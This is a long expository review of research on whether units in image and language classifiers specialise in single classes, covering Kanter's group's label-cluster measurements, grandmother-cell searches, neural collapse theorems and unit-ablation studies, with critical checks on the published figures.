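All these quantities are calculated by dividing each filter's matrix by its own maximum and then counting each entry as 0 or 1. A filter with faint output fields therefore counts as much as one with strong fields, and the group acknowledges that this could put the ratios far from reality. For layer 10, it also added up the actual fields of the above-threshold entries, which gave an average signal of 301 and a total noise of 9.7, a ratio of 31. Counting entries had given 26.95 and 1.3, a ratio of about 21. In this layer, at least, the correct label still leads when the strength of the fields is included.

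### Ratio and accuracy in VGG-16

The group thinks deep learning works because noise falls from layer to layer and the ratio rises as a result. The published figures for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 allow a direct check. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Layer | Readout accuracy | Noise elements per filter | Clusters per filter | Labels per cluster | Signal divided by external noise |
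|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.352 | 987.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.439 | 552.4 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.577 | 117.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| 13 | 0.745 | 277.1 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

The account fits the results well up to layer 10. The noise falls by a factor of 60, and the ratio and accuracy both rise at every step. At layer 13, the noise jumps to 17 times its layer 10 level, but accuracy hardly changes. Layer 13's readout labels 74.5% of the pictures correctly, against 57.7% for layer 7, even though layer 13 has the lower ratio. Including the internal noise makes no important difference, since the ratios for layers 7, 10 and 13 become 5.8, 24 and 3.6.

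(Anyone who checks the paper will find an external noise of about 29 for layer 4, which would exceed the signal of 18. The formula gives 7.1. The larger figure is close to what one gets by entering 512 filters instead of the layer's 128.)

The group argues that layers 11 to 13 are redundant for such small pictures. After three pooling steps the feature map is only 4 by 4, and three 3-by-3 filters in a row cover a 7-by-7 area. Every position can therefore draw on the whole picture by layer 10, so further layers have nothing new to combine.

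This is a good explanation of why accuracy stops rising. It does not explain how accuracy survives a sevenfold drop in the quantity that supposedly produces it. The networks with fewer labels make the difficulty plainer, because the last three layers are just as redundant in them:

| Labels | Accuracy, layer 10 | Accuracy, layer 13 | Noise elements, layer 10 | Noise elements, layer 13 | Ratio, layer 10 | Ratio, layer 13 |
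|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 13.6 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 12.3 | 51.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 18.2 | 123.9 | 21.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.752 | 0.745 | 16.3 | 277.1 | 31.9 | 4.7 |

Layer 13 is slightly cleaner than layer 10 with 10 or 20 labels but much noisier with 40 or more. The two layers have almost the same accuracy in every row. Redundancy cannot be the cause of the rise in noise, because all five networks have redundancy and the noise rises in only three.

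A likelier cause is that a filter in layer 13 passes on a single number, so it produces the same pattern of fields whenever it is active, while a filter in layer 10 passes on four numbers. If a layer-13 filter is active for many of the hundred classes, strong fields appear in many places outside any cluster. The readout layer can still classify well by combining 512 such filters, which suggests that the noise elements of different filters cancel out or that the readout uses them.

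In layer 10, the ratio rises fivefold from 10 labels to 100, while accuracy falls by 18 percentage points. This comparison is less damaging, because choosing among 100 labels is harder than choosing among 10. But it still shows that a ratio of 32 has no fixed meaning, and that we cannot use it to estimate how accurate a network will be.

### Ratio and accuracy in EfficientNet-B0

EfficientNet-B0 is the best evidence for the account. The group measured it at the last stage and at the end of each stage that halves the size of the feature map. The ratios again come from the published averages.

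| Stage | Filters | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Ratio, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Ratio, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.259 | 1.3 | 0.022 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.426 | 1.9 | 0.065 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.502 | 2.0 | 0.136 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.503 | 2.0 | 0.187 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 192 | 0.729 | 3.2 | 0.489 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1,280 | 0.867 | 11.4 | 0.750 | 14.6 |

On CIFAR-100 the two columns move together, and neither changes between stages 4 and 5. On ImageNet they move together except at stage 3. The group points out that this stage has 24 filters, whose clusters can hold about 600 labels in total. Around half of the 1,000 labels appear in no cluster, so an average over labels means little there.

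However, the number of filters and the ratio both rise from stage 3 onwards. A readout layer with 1,280 inputs would probably be more accurate than one with 40 whatever the filters responded to, so we can't attribute the gain in accuracy to cleaner clusters from this table alone.

Comparing the two architectures raises the same problem as VGG-16 did. EfficientNet-B0 is far more accurate than VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 (0.867 against 0.752), but the ratio in its last stage is 11.4, against 31.9 in layer 10 of VGG-16. The group concedes that an architecture with a higher ratio is not necessarily more accurate. It suggests that EfficientNet-B0 gains from its larger signal, about 64 against 27 for VGG-16, and from the way its fields are distributed over the test pictures.

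Neither the ratio nor the size of the signal ranks these three networks correctly by accuracy. Signal size could well matter, since a sum over more filters is steadier even when the ratio stays the same. But the published averages put the signal at 67 for layer 13 of VGG-16 and at 46, not 64, for EfficientNet-B0. Layer 13 has the largest signal of the three and the lowest accuracy. The remaining candidate is the distribution of the fields, which the averages do not describe.

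It is also hard to predict from this account how many filters a task needs. The group says that 1,280 filters might be too few for 100,000 labels, since every label must appear in at least one cluster, but that filters might accommodate the extra labels by forming many more small clusters, as they already do on ImageNet. The account is compatible with both outcomes.

### Single nodes in a vision transformer

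A transformer block has two parts. The first, attention, calculates how much weight each position in the picture should give every other position, then takes a weighted average of their contents. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own set of weights. The second part is a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. As in ResNet, a shortcut connection runs around each part.

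Koresh and colleagues studied CCT-7/3x1, a compact transformer with seven such blocks. It prepares the picture with a convolutional layer, whereas other vision transformers cut it into patches. It has 3.7 million weights and labels 80.9% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly, which makes it smaller and more accurate than VGG-16.

Each block produces 256 numbers at each of 256 positions, and a node here is one of the 256 numbers produced at every position. The readout layer combines each node's values across all positions using learned weights, then connects the 256 results to the 100 labels. The rest of the measurement is the same as for filters. The ratios in this table are as published and include both kinds of noise.

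| Block | Readout accuracy | Clusters per node | Labels per cluster | Noise elements per node | Signal divided by total noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 517.5 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 475.4 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 411.9 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 346.9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 318.5 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 0.797 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 299.5 | 2.25 |
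| 7 | 0.811 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 417.2 | 3.28 |

Koresh and colleagues conclude that transformers and convolutional networks share one learning mechanism. The direction of the trend supports them, apart from a small dip at block 5, but its size fits much less well. Between blocks 1 and 6, accuracy rises by 33 percentage points while the ratio rises only from 1.74 to 2.25, on a scale where 1 means no relation to the labels. In block 7, the ratio rises by almost half while accuracy gains only 1.4 points.

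The noise itself rises in block 7, from about 300 elements per node to 417. Koresh and colleagues explain that the diagonal more than offsets this, since the number of labels in a node's clusters more than doubles, from 6.8 to 14.6. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio now improves because nodes favour more labels, whereas in VGG-16 it was supposed to improve because filters became cleaner.

Koresh and colleagues also describe the noise elements as negligible when they explain how one node narrows the choice of labels. But a node in block 7, with 4.9 clusters of 2.9 labels, has about 41 entries inside clusters and ten times as many outside. The transformer also outperforms VGG-16 on the same dataset, even though its ratio of entries inside clusters to entries outside is about a tenth of VGG-16's in layer 10.

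Units inside the block look less noisy. The 512 hidden units of the small fully connected network in block 7 average 1.34 clusters of 1.65 labels, with only 58 noise elements. The difference may come from the shortcut connections. Koresh and colleagues found that, at one point in block 7, the fields carried by the shortcut were about eight times as strong as those of the layer it bypasses, and they infer that the shortcut largely determines the clusters. If so, a node's clusters at the end of a block mostly reflect what earlier blocks have accumulated.

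### Four heads that share out the labels

The more striking transformer result concerns groups of nodes. Each block of CCT-7/3x1 has four attention heads of 64 nodes. Koresh and colleagues attached a readout layer directly to the attention output of block 7, and it reached an accuracy of 0.786. For each head, they then counted how many of the 64 nodes have a given label in one of their clusters.

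They assigned a label to a head if its count there was at least twice its count in any other head. This assigned 74 of the 100 labels, with 23, 15, 15 and 21 going to the four heads in turn. Each head, used alone, also classifies its own labels more accurately than the other heads do.

The heads start out alike except for their random weights, and during training they come to specialise in different labels without being assigned any. Koresh and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, a term from physics for cases such as a cooling magnet, which settles into one of several equally stable directions. The division of labels among heads is much weaker one block earlier, where only 39 labels meet the criterion and 26 of them belong to a single head.

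The factor of two is arbitrary, so Koresh and colleagues varied it. In block 7, about 70 labels qualify for any factor between 1.5 and 2.5, whereas earlier blocks reach that number only with factors below 1.4. The division is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the cut-off. Randomly reshuffling the 256 nodes among four imaginary heads would be a more direct test, because it would show how many labels pass the criterion by chance.

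The paper does compare its results with chance for the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, a grouping the network never sees during training. The table shows how many superclasses have all five, four or three of their labels assigned to the same head. The last three rows are averages over 50,000 random selections.

| Labels chosen by | Number of labels | All five | Four | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 23 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
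| Head 2 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Head 3 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head 4 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance | 25 | 0.015 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Chance | 20 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Chance | 15 | 0.0007 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Head 1 has two complete superclasses, while random sets of 25 labels contain 0.015 on average, so chance does not explain the result. The heads evidently respond to something that related classes have in common, and appearance is the obvious candidate. A head whose nodes respond to some visual property of fish would collect the fish labels even if it had no tendency to divide up labels as such. The superclass result is therefore strong evidence that the groups are meaningful, but it fits the view that units detect shared features at least as well as the view that they specialise in labels.

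The full network is also slightly more accurate on labels that have a head of their own, averaging 0.82 against 0.78 for the rest. Koresh and colleagues say that dividing the labels among heads improves accuracy. But the reason could equally be that classes with a distinctive look are easier both to recognise and for one head to capture.

The division appeared again on Flowers-102, which has 102 kinds of flower. A closely related network, with an accuracy of about 97%, had 7 labels that met the criterion in block 4, 24 in block 5, 50 in block 6 and 68 in block 7. The division did not appear on CIFAR-10, where no head dominates the accuracy of any label. Koresh and colleagues think this is because one head can handle many more than three labels, so CIFAR-10's ten labels do not have to be divided among four heads.

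### Networks with more heads

If the division were essential, networks in which it cannot form should do worse. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) split the 256 nodes of the last attention layer into 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads and retrained the network each time. They measured each head by connecting all its nodes to the readout layer at once.

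| Heads | Nodes per head | Network accuracy | Labels in each head's clusters | Heads that favour a given label | Signal divided by total noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.809 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 277 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.806 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 247 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.810 | 18.0 | 2.9 | 31 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.807 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 |

Whole heads look very different from single nodes. Each head has many clusters, nearly all of which contain only one label. With more heads, the sets of labels overlap, and with 32 heads each label appears in about five of them. Gross and colleagues conclude that networks with many heads do not rely on the division that Koresh and colleagues found. Since accuracy is the same with 4 heads as with 32, the division seems to be one way a transformer can be organised, rather than a requirement for its success.

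The last column is harder on the general account than anything in VGG-16, because here the dataset, the depth and the number of nodes are all the same. The ratio falls by a factor of 26 and accuracy does not change. Gross and colleagues say that the larger number of heads offsets the greater noise of each. But the ratio already adds up the signal and the noise over all heads, so the offset must come from something the ratio leaves out, perhaps the steadier sum that more heads provide. (They also print a ratio of 14.8 for the four-head network, in a table that gives its noise as 0.1. The other published figures imply a noise of 0.005 and a ratio of 277.)

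In the ordinary seven-block network, the ratio for whole heads rises with accuracy at every step, from 14.4 in block 1 to 277 in block 7. But a network with only one block reaches an accuracy of about 0.71, even though Gross and colleagues describe its noise levels as similar to those in the first blocks of the larger network. The readout's accuracy in the larger network is 0.31 in block 1 and 0.44 in block 2.

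Another of their experiments bears on whether errors are independent, which affects how much it helps to add up many weak pieces of evidence. They summed the outputs of four networks with different arrangements of heads and layers. The four had an average accuracy of 0.813, and their sum reached 0.851. Summing four copies of the standard network that differed only in their random starting weights raised accuracy much less, from 0.809 to 0.822. If two networks with an accuracy of 0.81 made independent errors, they would be right together or wrong together on 69% of the pictures. The real figure was about 87% for the varied networks and 88.5% for the copies. Even separately trained networks mostly fail on the same pictures, which makes independent errors among the units of a single network even less likely.

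### Language models and outside checks

The group has since reported similar patterns in BERT-6, a small language model that it trained to sort sentences into 64 categories. In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) found that each node in the last block had between one and two clusters of about one label each, using a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.3. In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) used a different measure and found that a single attention node can correctly identify at least some examples of about 4.5 categories.

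By November 2026 the group was treating specialisation as established. In *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026) write that recent studies indicate that filters, heads and nodes specialise in distinct labels. They ask whether training could steer some units towards classes distinguished by local details and others towards classes distinguished by overall pattern.

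All the cluster measurements described so far come from Kanter and his co-workers. A limited search found no independent replication and no published criticism of the method. Cost is unlikely to have prevented replication on the smaller datasets, since the group ran its experiments on Google Colab, a rented computing service open to anyone.

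## The view that some units stand for a single class

Kanter's group found almost no filters in layer 13 of VGG-16 that recognise just one class. About a decade earlier, other researchers had begun to look for such units in other networks, using other measures. They took the question from neuroscience. On the localist view, one cell can stand for one thing. On the rival, distributed view, a pattern of activity across many cells represents each thing, and each cell takes part in many patterns.

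### From grandmother cells to filters

Around 1969, the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told his MIT students about an imaginary surgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every cell that responded to her. The surgeon then moved on to "grandmother cells". The term began largely as a joke, although Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years before.

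The idea gained some support in 2005, when researchers recorded from the brains of epilepsy patients and found cells that fired for pictures of one celebrity, such as Jennifer Aniston. The researchers did not conclude that these were grandmother cells, because they had shown a limited set of pictures and the same cell might also have fired for someone they hadn't included. This problem is much smaller in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit's response to every picture in the dataset.

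### How many filters a class needs

The ten pictures that activate a filter most strongly may all show cats even if the filter barely responds to most other cats. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, therefore set a stricter test, in which a grandmother filter for cats must respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. It needs high precision, meaning that most pictures above some activation threshold show cats, and high recall, meaning that most pictures of cats are above that threshold.

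One study tested the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network whose success on ImageNet in 2012 made convolutional networks popular. The test pictures came from PASCAL, a dataset with 20 classes, and showed only the objects, so the filters could not respond to the background. Filters that came close to standing for a single class existed for only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat.

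Agrawal and colleagues then counted how many filters it takes to recognise each class. They trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top-ranked filters alone. The table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the performance with all 256, for some classes.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
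|---|---|---|
| person | 1 | 15 |
| cat | 2 | 20 |
| car | 3 | 30 |
| bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| bird | 15 | 80 |
| cow | 15 | 100 |
| sofa | 25 | 100 |

The result for "person" is less striking than it looks because people are the most common class in PASCAL, and the performance score is higher for common classes even when a filter responds at random.

The 90% figures are hard to reconcile with single-class filters. If the 256 filters were divided among the 20 classes, each class would have about 13, yet every class needs at least 15 and the median class needs 40. The requirements for all 20 classes total 970 filters, so the average filter would have to serve almost four classes. The comparison with the clusters reported by Kanter's group is only rough, because AlexNet was trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes rather than these 20, and because filters with large negative weights, which help by indicating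 that a class is absent, also rank high.

Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful filters for each class and found little overlap between the lists. But with 20 lists and only 256 filters, the lists have to share some. The average overlap between two lists cannot be lower than about 15%, and chance alone would give 19.5%, so there was hardly any room for a result that would favour specialists.

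### Units that look like detectors

The localist view did better under more generous measures. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network trained to recognise scenes and found units that reliably detected objects, even though none of the training labels named an object. A lamp unit in such a network would stand for one kind of object but not a single label, since bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms all contain lamps. It would probably appear in a single-unit matrix as a cluster of classes.

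In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, an ImageNet network with five convolutional layers. They counted the classes among the 100 pictures that activated each unit most strongly. In layer 5, more than half of the units had fewer than 40 classes, and one in five had fewer than 20. A random set of 100 pictures would have about 95 classes. A few units came close to a single class, including one for ladybirds in layer 5 and one for digital clocks as early as layer 2.

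Most of these units are therefore far more selective than chance but far less selective than a grandmother cell. The count somewhat understates their selectivity, because a single stray picture adds a whole class. A unit with 81 pictures of ladybirds and 19 others, each of a different class, would count as responding to 20 classes.

### Gale and colleagues' search in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, suspected that researchers disagreed about single-class units because they measured different things. They applied several measures to the same 233 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in its two fully connected hidden layers, fc6 and fc7. They tested these units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

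No unit met the strictest measure, which counts a unit as localist if every picture of its class activates it more strongly than any picture of another class. By contrast, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in fc7 scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index. Only 14 of these units had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 pictures that activated them most strongly, a measure close to the one Zhou and colleagues had used.

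The measures can give different results for the same unit. Of the 60 pictures that most strongly activate one unit in fc6, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so by the criterion of Zhou and colleagues it is clearly a Monarch detector. But 72 of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch pictures do not activate it at all. For the best unit found in the search, also a Monarch unit, only 8% of the Monarch pictures produced a stronger activation than every picture of something else.

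Gale and colleagues also chose the threshold that best separated each unit's class from all the others, but at least 96% of the pictures above it still belonged to other classes. This largely reflects how rare each class is. The best unit by this measure had an informedness of 0.91, which is the share of its own class above the threshold minus the share of other pictures above it. At most 9% of the other pictures can therefore have been above the threshold, but with about 720,000 of them, that allows up to 65,000 false alarms, compared with at most 1,241 correct detections. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the pictures, most pictures above the threshold of a unit with the same informedness would belong to its class. How localist a unit looks therefore depends partly on how many classes the dataset has.

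Their finding that units score nearly as high for a second class is harder to explain away. If high selectivity meant that a unit stood for one class, its score for the second should be much lower, but the mean index in fc7 was 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the second. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan.

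People did not see single objects in most of these units either. Gale and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate each unit and asked volunteers whether the pictures showed a common object. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in the last convolutional layer and fc6.

The group then checked units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had labelled bus detectors. The VGG-16 unit with the highest precision was active for 99% of the buses, and its mean activation was ten times higher for buses than for other pictures. But it was also active for 49% of the other pictures, and only about half of its strongest responses were to buses.

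Perfect single-class units exist in some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Bowers and colleagues found units that responded to one letter or word in networks that had to hold several words in memory at once, but none in networks that learned words one at a time. They argued that a network needs such units to keep simultaneous items from blending together. An image classifier doesn't need them for this purpose because it processes one picture at a time. However, Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of the recurrent networks could also explain the difference.

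### Grandmother neurons without labels

AlexNet and the networks in the other early searches are now long out of date. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) is a more recent paper that claims to have found grandmother neurons. The method treats each picture's activations as an arrow in a space with one axis per unit. It turns a cone step by step through the plane of two axes and counts the arrows inside it at each step. If the count peaks whenever the cone points along an axis, the arrows cluster around the axes of single units.

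Bird found such peaks after training but not before. When Bird applied the activation function along rotated axes, the arrows gathered around the new axes instead of the original ones. This is good evidence that the activation function gives single units their special role, which supports studying units one at a time.

The evidence for grandmother neurons is weaker. Bird studied autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a picture and never see a label, and picked three units by hand from a network trained on CIFAR pictures. One responds in one direction to ships and airplanes and in the other to frogs, horses, trucks and deer, which Bird interprets as separating water and sky from woodland. Another separates vehicles from pets, and the third may respond to eyes, or to headlights that resemble them. Bird calls these findings preliminary and says some units showed no such pattern. Each of the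 three units responds to several classes, so they are better examples of units that respond to a shared visual feature than of units that stand for a single class.

### Why theory predicts single-class units

The best argument for single-class units is mathematical. When training continues after a network classifies every training picture correctly, the activations in the last hidden layer often settle into a pattern called neural collapse. The activations for all pictures of a class converge on the class average. Once the overall average is subtracted, the class averages have equal lengths and point as far from one another as possible.

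For layers with ReLU units, several theorems go further and predict that the class averages are orthogonal even before the subtraction. Write $\bar h_{ik}$ for the average activation of unit $k$ on class $i$. For any two classes $i$ and $j$, orthogonality means

$$\sum_k \bar h_{ik}\,\bar h_{jk} = 0 .$$

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so this sum can be zero only if every term is zero. A unit with an average of 2.0 for automobiles and 1.5 for dogs would add 3.0 to the sum, and no other term could cancel it. Each unit can therefore be active for at most one class.

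In the cross-entropy version of the theory, which uses the usual loss function for classifiers, the output weights follow the same pattern. With ten classes, a ship unit has a positive weight to "ship" and a negative weight one-ninth as large to each of the other nine labels. Its single-unit matrix would have one entry above the threshold, giving one cluster of one label and no noise elements.

Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, prove that the best possible solution has orthogonal class averages under these conditions:

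- Every class has the same number of training pictures.
- No activation is negative.
- Training penalises both large output weights and large activations.
- The earlier layers are flexible enough to give each picture any activations whatever.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* that the averages stay orthogonal even when class sizes differ, though they then vary in length and the network cannot tell very small classes apart.

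Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, found that networks trained with squared error and no restriction on the sign of the activations have orthogonal class averages only if the output layer has no constant term. With a free constant, the averages sum to zero, which ReLU units cannot achieve unless they all output zero. Orthogonal averages also require at least as many units as classes.

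The assumption of unlimited flexibility is the least realistic. Hong and Ling show that a network with a single hidden layer may fail to collapse, however wide it is, if the data have too few dimensions or the classes are too noisy. With two hidden layers, collapse is the best solution if the first layer is wide enough. These theorems describe the best solution but don't show that training finds it.

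Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that training can find such a solution even without a penalty. In a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, each unit turns towards the pictures of one class early in training. After some point, the unit is active for every training picture of that class and for no others.

The proof requires any two pictures of the same class to be positively correlated and any two of different classes to be negatively correlated. Raw photographs cannot meet this condition, because pixel values are never negative. With more than two classes, each unit must also favour a class before training. For ten classes, the cosine between a unit's starting output weights and the ideal weights for its class must be at least 0.94. The result therefore shows that training preserves and completes an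 existing specialisation, but it provides little evidence about a randomly initialised VGG-16. Min and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and expect that further work can relax the second.

### Why measured clusters are larger than one

Filters with three labels each are compatible with neural collapse as researchers usually observe it. In the balanced arrangement of 30 clusters described earlier, each of ten labels is in nine clusters and each pair of labels shares two. If every filter has an activation of 1 for its three labels and 0 for the rest, the dot product of a class average with itself is 9, and its dot product with any other class average is 2.

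Subtracting the overall average changes these numbers to 6.3 and −0.7. The class averages then all have the same length, and every pair has a cosine of −1/9, which is the pattern of neural collapse. Orthogonal class averages with a squared length of 7 would give the same 6.3 and −0.7. Single-class units achieve the same separation with less activation, so a penalty on activations favours them. Ordinary training usually penalises weights instead, but Hong and Ling chose the penalty on activations because it is easier to analyse.

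Neither the choice of layer nor the choice of pictures seems to explain the clusters that Kanter's group found. The theorems concern the last hidden layer. In the standard VGG-16, two more hidden layers follow layer 13, but in VGG-6 the measured layer feeds the output directly, and its clusters still average 2.6 labels. The theorems also concern training pictures. The published matrices mostly come from test pictures, but Tzach and colleagues found almost the same cluster sizes with training pictures.

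In layer 13 of VGG-16, a label can join a filter's cluster only if its pictures activate the filter, on average, at least 30% as strongly as pictures of the class that activates it most. This threshold of 0.3 does not explain the sharing either, because a lower threshold could only reveal more of it. The layer's filters are active for several classes, so its class averages are not orthogonal.

The most likely explanation is that training stops well short of the ideal solution or moves toward a different one. Cluster sizes in the same layer fit the first possibility quite well. When the dataset has three labels, almost every cluster has a single label, as the theory predicts, but the clusters grow with the number of labels. The theorems do not account for this growth, because they predict single-class units for any number of classes up to the number of units. Perhaps a network gets closer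 to the ideal when it has fewer classes to separate. One could check by measuring the angles between class averages during training, before and after subtracting the overall average. If the network is moving toward single-class units, the angles before subtraction should approach 90 degrees, whereas in the balanced arrangement of three-label filters they would stay at about 77.

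## The view that class preference is largely a by-product

A unit can be far more active for ships than for anything else even if the network can recognise ships without it. Other units may carry the same information, or later layers may give the unit's output little weight. Average activations can't distinguish these cases from one where the unit is essential, so researchers have to change the unit and see how the network's output changes.

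The main evidence that class preference is a by-product comes from two sets of experiments. Morcos and colleagues switched off units in trained networks, and Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks to have weaker or stronger class preferences from the start.

### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit by fixing its activation at zero for every image. In cumulative ablation, they removed more and more units in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. They removed units from all layers of their network for handwritten digits, but only from the last three layers of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

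Morcos and colleagues first compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained with some or all of the labels shuffled. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its picture, so a network can learn it only by memorising it. Before any ablation, both kinds labelled almost all their training pictures correctly. As the researchers removed units, accuracy on those pictures fell considerably faster in the memorising networks. They reason that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing any one unit is more likely to damage its performance.

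Morcos and colleagues also found the pattern without shuffled labels. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, and the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, tolerance of ablation and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91.

This is only indirect evidence about class preference. It suggests that good networks depend little on any one unit, which makes it doubtful that they depend on a few highly selective ones. Results on batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard average and spread, link reliance on single units to class selectivity. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were much more robust to ablation than networks trained without it, and their filters were much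 less class-selective.

### Selectivity and importance

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's class selectivity index with the increase in test loss after its removal. The index compares a unit's average response to the class that activates it most with its average response to all the others. Loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it can rise even when the network's classifications stay the same.

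In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less.

This negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Selectivity rises with depth, while ablation does more damage in early layers, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the early layers accounted for almost all of the negative relationship and the later layers showed no relationship. The results support the claim that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but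 give much less support to Morcos and colleagues' further suggestion that selective units may be harmful.

Because the index can be low for a unit that is informative about several classes, Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. An idealised on-off unit that is on for exactly one of ten equally common classes has an index of 1 and provides 0.47 bits of information about the label. If it is on for exactly three classes, its index falls to 0.64, but it provides 0.88 bits. A search for important units by mutual information would therefore rank the three-class unit above the single-class unit.

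Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage, though the two did seem somewhat related in very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Kanter's group finds its cleanest CIFAR-10 clusters in the last convolutional layer, so its account may still hold in the late layers.

### Damage to particular classes

All these measurements average over classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs showing 365 kinds of scene.

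One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. An overall drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points when summed across classes, and these two classes account for 38 of them.

Other units show a similar pattern to the bed unit. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

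Both sets of results can be true. Suppose that removing unit A from a CIFAR-10 network lowers accuracy on ships by 6 points and leaves the other classes unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. Removing A lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 1 point for B, but does six times as much damage to the worst-hit class. If A is also the more selective unit, selectivity will fail to predict overall damage but still predict damage to a particular class. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the AlexNet trained on Places, where removing more selective units did less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class.

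The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some damage whatever one removes, so Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions. They applied a random rotation to the activations of all the units, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Removing a real unit hurt its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so picking the worst class does not fully explain the damage.

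They also removed several units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. On average, removing the first five lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, although ten units are only about 4% of the layer. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

However, a unit's preference is only a rough guide to which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, using three networks for training and two others for testing. The classifier did far better than chance, but it was right for only 38% of units.

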